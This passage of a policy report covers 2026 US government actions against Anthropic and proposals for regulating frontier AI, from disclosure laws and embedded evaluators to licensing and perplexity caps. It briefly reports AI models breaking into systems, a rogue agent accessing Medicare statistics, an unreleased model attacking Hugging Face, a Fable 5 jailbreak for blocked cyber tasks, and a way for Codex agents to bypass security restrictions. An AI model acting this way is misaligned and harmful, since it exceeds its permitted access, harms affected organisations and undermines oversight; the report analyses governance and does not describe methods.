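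The full court does not seem to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing because it thinks the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to take the case because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has established that figure.

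### The government kept using Claude

While these cases went on, parts of the government used the models that other parts were restricting. US forces had reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of Al Jazeera and Reuters reporting. The US–Israeli offensive against Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The military also used Anthropic's models to support that war, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

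Intelligence agencies also wanted the newer models. According to April news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had started using Mythos Preview. The agency collects foreign communications and is part of the Defense Department, which had just called Mythos's maker a threat. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and patching flaws, and that the whole government was dealing with it.

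Lin thought this showed that officials had never really feared sabotage. The government gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California no evidence explaining why it would seek to work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. A more charitable explanation is that armed forces can't replace a working system overnight, and a department can distrust a supplier while still needing it. The phase-out fits that explanation. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, the department was on course to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

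On 20 November, the day after Anthropic listed its shares, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the department was using Claude at all, he said it was not using the model for war, for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His full answer, quoted in Freedom Bunker, does not rule out other uses, such as protecting the department's own computers.

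### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users on 9 June. Three days later, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable 5. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. that day. Lutnick told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national anywhere, including those it employed.

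Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department acted under national security export controls, which keep sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreigners. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the letter covered engineers at Anthropic's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations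 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government did not publish the letter. Outsiders therefore know its contents mostly from Anthropic, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the department had sent it.

Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way of getting Fable 5 to help with blocked cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably right if any jailbreak is enough to stop a deployment, because the UK's AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. But Anthropic was losing money every day that the models were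 off, which gave it an incentive to call the flaw small. Officials may also have had information they could not put in a letter.

The choice of remedy is harder to defend. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the letter left Americans free to use Fable 5. The letter also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer restrictions to get round. A limit based on nationality makes more sense if officials were worried about foreign governments getting hold of the models' cyber capabilities. In that case, the jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

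The suspension lasted about 18 days, or roughly 8% to 15% of a four-to-seven-month head start over open-weight models. This was a noticeable loss for security teams relying on Mythos 5. They could still use older models in the meantime, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

The government has since begun helping Anthropic vet applicants for the top tier of access, which provides the least restricted models. This may improve the vetting, but it means a major user of these models helps choose the other users.

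### What allies learned

Mythos 5 was meant partly for Anthropic's cyber-defence partners, some of them outside the United States. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allies, so it applied equally to an engineer at a British water company and a hostile intelligence officer.

Allied access did return, and AISI, part of the British government, was testing Mythos 5 by late July. But an organisation that builds its cyber defences around a model has to consider that another order could interrupt its access. That worry is behind the Stimson Center's warning that countries may turn to Chinese models.

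An ally could also avoid the risk by running an open-weight model, which Washington could not switch off. If the order pushes allies towards such models, American restrictions will have less effect, including those that also protect allies.

### Speed without published rules

The government's advantage is speed. It acted on the day Amazon raised the alarm, whereas Anthropic took about three months to discover the first break-in by its own models. If a released model could bring down power grids, most people would want someone to have the authority to shut it off the same day, even if its developer objected.

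But officials were using laws written for other purposes. Congress passed the statute in the California case in 2010 because it worried that the global market in information technology left military systems open to attack. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they offered no obvious way to require a better filter. A developer reading either law in January could not have known which refusals would get it blacklisted or how bad a jailbreak had to be before it lost its customers. Developers do at least publish their own capability thresholds, though these are vague.

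Critics also say officials can use such powers to punish a company. The evidence is much stronger in the Defense Department case, where Lin found retaliation after reading the government's own documents. The Washington court, however, rejected the same charge against the designation it reviewed. For the June order, critics can point to little more than the timing and the earlier quarrel. Amazon's warning was a separate reason to act, and the models were back in less than three weeks. A government that wanted to ruin Anthropic would probably have kept them off for longer. Still, officials will find it hard to prove good faith when an order is unpublished, and developers may be slower to report a weakness to a government that has treated one of them this way.

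A good argument for public authority is that somebody has to decide, and it can't be the company. Anthropic should not be the only judge of whether a flaw in its best-selling product is serious, for the same reason that it should not decide how a country fights. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, since he has called for regulation of every American frontier developer. But it does not follow that the authority should belong to officials who also need the product, or that they should exercise that authority without giving reasons.

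Lin's ruling would require the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before imposing penalties like these. The Washington court let the Defense Department act first, on grounds of urgency. For now, whether a developer gets a hearing before the government blacklists it depends largely on which statute officials choose.

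## What rules and outside checks have been passed or proposed?

Unlike the laws that officials used against Anthropic in 2026, a law written for frontier models could specify in advance what developers must do, who will check, and what happens if they fall short. Lawmakers have passed some AI-specific rules, mostly about disclosure, and companies, academics and politicians have proposed much stronger ones. The table lists the arrangements by how much they leave to the developer, starting with the most.

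| Arrangement | Who decides whether a model is safe enough | On what evidence | At which stage | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Internal controls and outside audits | Left to the companies | None in law |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Its own published framework, tests and incident reports | Mainly release | Fines |
| EU AI Act | The developer, then the European Commission | The developer's documents and the Commission's tests | Mainly once the model is on the market | Fines and forced withdrawal |
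| Federal test without a power to block | The developer, after the test | A government evaluation | Before release | The tester cannot stop a release |
| Amodei's five principles | A government agency | Risk assessments, licensed testing and embedded evaluators | Before training, internal use and release | The agency can block the model |
| Licensing | A government agency | The applicant's case for safety | Before release, perhaps before training | No licence, no model |

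### Promises and disclosure

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ASPI (2026), a weekly digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the accord covers internal risk controls and external audits, and that Trump called it "morally binding" while rejecting new federal rules. The White House was considering a ten-person committee to oversee it. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to run a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had just ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The force can put pressure on companies, but the accord includes no penalties, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps displeasing a large customer.

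The accord may not have changed much so far. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing its first embedded evaluators in October, but the company had promised those evaluators more than two weeks before signing.

California's SB 53 has had legal force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

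These laws turn some of a company's promises into duties that a state can enforce, but the company still writes the promises. To show why the wording matters, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity and then allegedly released without safeguards that some critics thought its own framework required. If a framework is ambiguous enough, a prosecutor may struggle to show that the company broke it. Zvi also points out, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California can presumably enforce the compliance framework but not any stricter commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

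California's duty to report critical incidents is narrower than it sounds, because these mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The break-ins by Google's Gemini model in May, which the company disclosed four months later, probably would not have to be reported.

ASPI reports that the Australian government wants AI companies to tell both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency, when an agent goes rogue. OpenAI had just apologised for unauthorised access to Medicare statistics and for notifying Australia late. The government hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026.

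### Audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure by requiring audits from 2028, so that someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. Financial auditors can rely on accounting standards that took decades to settle, but AI auditors have nothing comparable for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor today could confirm that a company ran the tests in its policy, but not that a model that passed them is safe.

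Outside reviewers can still find faults that a company has missed or played down. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR then assessed the same part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on this disagreement.

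Embedded evaluators see more than reviewers who work from a finished report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

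Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

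METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In it, the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's staff began this work with METR before the embedded programme and treat it as separate, but the redaction problem is similar. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

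McCandlish has a point, since publishing the fact that most needs checking here could also speed up the race. Letting a government agency read the full version in confidence would be better than publishing everything or asking the public to trust METR.

OpenAI set tighter limits in its own pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who was accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices. Besides the monitoring flaws that OpenAI says it has patched, they found a possible way for its Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose where OpenAI had redacted it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators expect more openness in future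 evaluations.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of rotating examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also report to an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can only report to the public and is there because Anthropic invited it.

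### The European Union's powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

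The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

However, the Act, the most powerful law in force, largely leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market. The worst loss-of-control incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face, happened at that stage. The model behind most of the attack was unreleased, so the Commission had no product to withdraw from the market.

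### Amodei's five principles

Each of Dario Amodei's proposals has asked for more government authority than the last. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also make developers publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator, neither of which California or New York requires. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the reports would be due at least every six months and that developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days.

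In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities had been advancing so much faster since the summer that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. On 30 November he turned the first two steps into a five-principle outline for American legislation.

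1. A developer would assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or deploys one internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
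3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with access roughly like an employee's. They could come from the government or from licensed private groups.
4. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen it, and work on safety and security would probably be exempt.
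5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that passed a threshold without them.

The testing and threshold principles both let the government block a model, but on different grounds. Under the testing principle, it has to find that the model poses an unacceptable risk. Under the threshold principle, it only has to find that the model is too capable for its safeguards, even if nobody can show an imminent danger. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column with one of the fuller summaries of the plan, says that Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power and has CAISI in mind as the agency. In effect, he wants to turn the if-then rule in company safety policies into law, with an outsider deciding whether the condition has been met.

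Amodei also wants blocking decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Such a process would presumably have required the Commerce Department to give its reasons for the June order and let Anthropic respond.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which stops a chain reaction from speeding up out of control. A simple calculation shows why the comparison fits. Suppose that a developer always needs its newest model to build the next one, and that the work takes T days. With a wait of W days, the number of generations it can build in a year is:

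generations per year = 365 ÷ (T + W)

| Days to build a successor | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait slows development little when each generation takes a long time to build. If AI shortened that work to ten days, a 90-day wait would cut the rate of new generations by about nine-tenths. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast the models became.

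The calculation probably overstates the effect, because staff could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The rule also doesn't limit how much models improve between generations, so each of those four generations could be a much larger jump than the last. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI objects similarly in Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". An agency could respond by lengthening the wait, but it would have to do so before the jump happened.

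### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI has also proposed federal rules, in a blueprint called *Democratic governance of frontier AI*. In June the Institute for Security and Technology published comments, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on a federal framework that is probably OpenAI's, given the shared title. The framework's central requirement is an evaluation by CAISI before release. But according to the comments, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline.

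If a test takes 60 days and the deadline is 30, developers would release every model untested without breaking the law. Congress could cause the same result by underfunding CAISI. The Institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

Amodei's outline is stricter because it would let the government stop a model, even before training. The deadline is still useful, because without one, an understaffed agency with the power to block models could delay a harmless one for months. One way to combine the blocking power with a deadline would be to let the agency extend the deadline if it gives a written reason and continues testing.

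The Institute also questions the plan to use private assessors, who would need to build their organisations from scratch. It thinks a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

### Licences, approval and private regulators

Academics had proposed stronger rules before 2026. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) sets out three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are building, and ways to make developers comply. The strictest way is to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, or perhaps even to train one. A developer would then have to wait while officials were unsure about its model, whereas under ordinary regulation it can go ahead unless officials notice a problem and act on it.

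ASPI reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act, which would create an agency to license and audit frontier models, with independent auditors inside the laboratories. The bill would also ban recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards and approval were in place, require liability insurance, and make it a crime to knowingly disable safeguards.

Approving AI systems the way regulators approve medicines would be a form of licensing with fixed stages of evidence. A drug company tests on a few people, then on many, and the regulator decides at the end whether the benefits justify the risks. This weighing of benefits is attractive because developers' own policies lack it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), however, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the model fits. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed compound, a language model can do different things once someone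 gives it new tools. People in a drug trial have also agreed to take part, whereas OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face without its agreement.

Hadfield and Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government set the required results, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

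The design depends on the government being able to measure results. That might work for common failures, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice, but it works badly for rare disasters. If a lax private regulator let its clients run a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99¹⁰). Developers would want to hire it, and the government would see no reason to close it down. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses the same problem among evaluators. To prevent "evaluator shopping", a public scheme would rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

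### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, developers choose their own safeguards and pay damages afterwards if they chose badly. Courts already apply it, and nobody has to predict which safeguards will matter. Amodei wants to keep it alongside the new rules. He would hold companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with AI legislation.

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. It is worth $1 billion to society. But it saves a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed its shares according to Hot Air, only $150 million on average, so the company's shareholders would be better off without it.

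Compulsory insurance, as in Khanna's bill, would provide money for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. But insurers usually base prices on past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to use. They would probably also cap their cover far below $10 trillion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts could award extra damages after small accidents that might have been much worse. That would suit the summer's break-ins, where losses seem to have been modest.

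### Who would benefit from new rules?

Critics on the right think Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition. A critic quoted by Hot Air says sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress would set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ training operations. He estimates that the actual frontier is around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. If he is right, the rules would reach much smaller companies than Amodei's essay suggests, and a fixed compliance cost of, say, $20 million a year would hurt them far more than Anthropic.

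The one good reason for a low threshold is that training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, in a little over two years developers could match a 10²⁷-operation model while staying below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A revenue test like California's is a better way to spare small companies than a higher computing threshold, though it would miss a small company that built something dangerous.

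Hot Air also argues that the evaluators share a movement, funders and friends with Anthropic. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and free use of their models. Its criticism of two Anthropic risk reports suggests that its approval is not automatic. Still, there are few experts, the companies choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that annoys a company might lose its access. A law that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove much of this dependence.

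It would not create more experts. At six people per company, the five or so frontier laboratories would need 30 evaluators, and Krell considers six far too few. Many qualified people work for the developers. Governments would have to hire them back at public salaries or pay private firms to do the evaluations.

### Delay to defenders and developers abroad

Requiring any approval before release also delays people who would use the model to protect their systems. If open-weight models are about four months behind, a 90-day review would use up three of the four months in which defenders could have an advantage. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review. Amodei's waiting period would not delay defenders, because the developer could sell the model in the meantime and would only be restricted from using it to build later ones.

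Chinese developers are harder to regulate. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), they published the weights of a new flagship model nearly every month in 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. An American law could restrict companies that sell such models in the United States, but regulators could not use it to recall copies that people had already downloaded or to inspect the laboratory that made them.

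Amodei's answer is to slow China by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and protecting American models from theft and from distillation, in which one developer trains its model on another's answers. This would give American companies time to be careful. His answer is weaker if Chinese models really are within a point of the best American ones, though a single index is poor evidence of that.

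### The case against new rules

Trump makes the simplest objection, that "whoever wins AI, wins." If powerful AI determines which countries lead, a rule that delays an American company by three months could do more harm than the accidents it prevents. Mark Zuckerberg told the laboratories in September to police themselves without waiting for permission or forming a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, said Amodei should not be in charge of Anthropic if he really thinks the technology could wipe people out.

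Sacks's remark is about Amodei's consistency, but an inconsistent author can still propose a good plan. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, makes the stronger objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. The Defense Department's blacklisting of Anthropic, which one judge found retaliatory, lends some support to that worry. An agency that could block any training run would have a more powerful means of retaliation. A published process and a right to a hearing would make abuse harder but would also slow the agency in a real emergency.

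People who oppose all new rules have to explain what they would rely on instead. They usually propose that companies police themselves, but the break-ins and late disclosures of 2026 happened under that arrangement. Those incidents did little lasting harm, and companies have tightened their security since. Still, to follow Zuckerberg's advice, the public would have to accept that the next failure will also be small.

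### The case that the rules are too weak

Other critics think even Amodei's plan would leave developers too free. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model could become. They say regulators would end up approving companies that carried on much as before. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

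Zvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they can be enforced effectively. He doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta could not game if it wanted to. Bad publicity alone gives a company little reason to write an informative report, so much depends on whether the regulator can block its next training run until it submits a better one.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but distrusts Anthropic. He says the only federal bill the company has promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Both provisions contradict what Amodei wrote a month later, that federal law should be a floor states can build on and that an agency should be able to act before danger is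 imminent. Bullock reports that people at Anthropic call the draft a mistake, but he doesn't believe them. He suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI bill they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to support one because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

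## Who else could own, cap or ban the strongest systems?

Even Amodei's plan for American legislation would leave private companies building the strongest models, though more slowly and under supervision. Some people want governments to build them instead, and others want nobody to build systems above a certain level.

### A national project

In a national project, a government would own the strongest models or direct the laboratories that build them. In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national project like the Manhattan Project to race to AI that matches or surpasses human abilities.

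A state owner would have no shareholders to satisfy, and it could merge rival laboratories so that none feared losing customers by waiting. Its intelligence agencies could help protect the model weights from state-backed attackers, which Anthropic says companies cannot do alone. But foreign rivals would remain, and a government that sees AI as a contest with China might take as many safety shortcuts as a company would.

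The government would also decide whose computers to protect first. This could help small hospitals and water companies, because a public laboratory could scan their software at the taxpayer's expense. But governments also want some flaws left unpatched so that their spies can use them. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited one Windows flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only in 2017, after somebody had stolen the agency's hacking tool. Attackers then used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals across England. A state that owned a model like Mythos Preview would have to decide thousands of times, mostly in secret, whether to get a flaw fixed or keep it for spying.

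Public ownership would also give one institution both the model and the power to use force. When Anthropic kept its two bans on military use, the Defense Department had to look for another supplier, but an employee of a state laboratory who objected could do little more than resign. Altman warned the UN Security Council in September against concentrating advanced AI in a few companies or countries, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. OpenAI has an interest in staying independent, though his warning also applies to OpenAI itself.

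ASPI reports that, in an interview with *TIME*, President Trump rejected nationalising the frontier laboratories and pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI as safeguards. Those agencies mostly act after somebody has broken the law, so they would be little help against a model that escapes during training.

Trump's position may still allow partial ownership. In 2025 his administration took a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the government veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials block a release without buying the company. Buying half of Anthropic would have cost about $750 billion when it listed its shares. Officials would still need experts to tell them when to use the veto.

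### A joint international laboratory

Several governments could also build the strongest models together. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments might set up a project that many existing efforts would join. People often compare this idea to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that few could have afforded alone.

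CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Openness works for particle physics, but a laboratory that published the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would arm attackers. A joint AI laboratory could share costs as CERN does, but it could not be as open.

Such a laboratory could offer every member's hospitals and utilities the same access to its cyber models. In June, the Commerce Department made American allies worry about losing access when it cut off foreign users of two Claude models. A shared laboratory would address that worry if its computers weren't all in the United States. Countries outside the project would still benefit from patches to shared software, but they would depend on its members for anything more. Each member's spies might also want to use the models against the other members.

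If companies could keep developing advanced AI, the laboratory would be one more competitor in the race, probably a slow one. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), in which a single international body would develop advanced AI and everyone else would have to stop. That would end the race if countries obeyed, but it would concentrate power even more than a national project would.

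Voting rules would then matter a great deal. If every member had a veto, one country could stop the others from shutting down a dangerous model. If a majority could decide, it could use the model over the minority's objections.

### OpenAI's proposal for a cap

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests.

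A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a passage has three tokens. A weak model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, equivalent on average to choosing between four equally likely tokens. A stronger model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. The log-perplexities are 1.39 and 0.69, and lower is better.

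OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure and published some of the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. The last two columns below show the scores converted, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
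| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki favours perplexity partly because OpenAI has tracked it for years and still finds it informative, whereas models soon reach the top score on most tests. He also argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, whether people or AI systems made the improvement. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

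Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit, because a developer with better methods can build a stronger model with the same number of chips. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The table does not establish that lower perplexity caused the mathematical results, because almost everything about these models improved over the same years. OpenAI also did not know beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. That is a reason to be careful before pushing perplexity lower, but it gives little guidance on where to stop.

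### Why the scores are hard to compare

Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, because laboratories test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally able model trained mostly on novels.

Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 12-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 6 (the sum of the negative log probabilities). If one divides the passage into three tokens and the other into six, their log-perplexities (loss per token) are 2 and 1, so the second wrongly appears much better. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.5.

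Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split into tokens the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft could do this only because OpenAI gave it the text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says the industry will need other test texts and may need to report scores per byte.

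Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including its reasoning models.

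A cap would also give developers a reason to make their models seem weaker. Developers now want a low score, but under a cap they might choose a harder text to get a higher one. Somebody else would have to choose the text and run the test.

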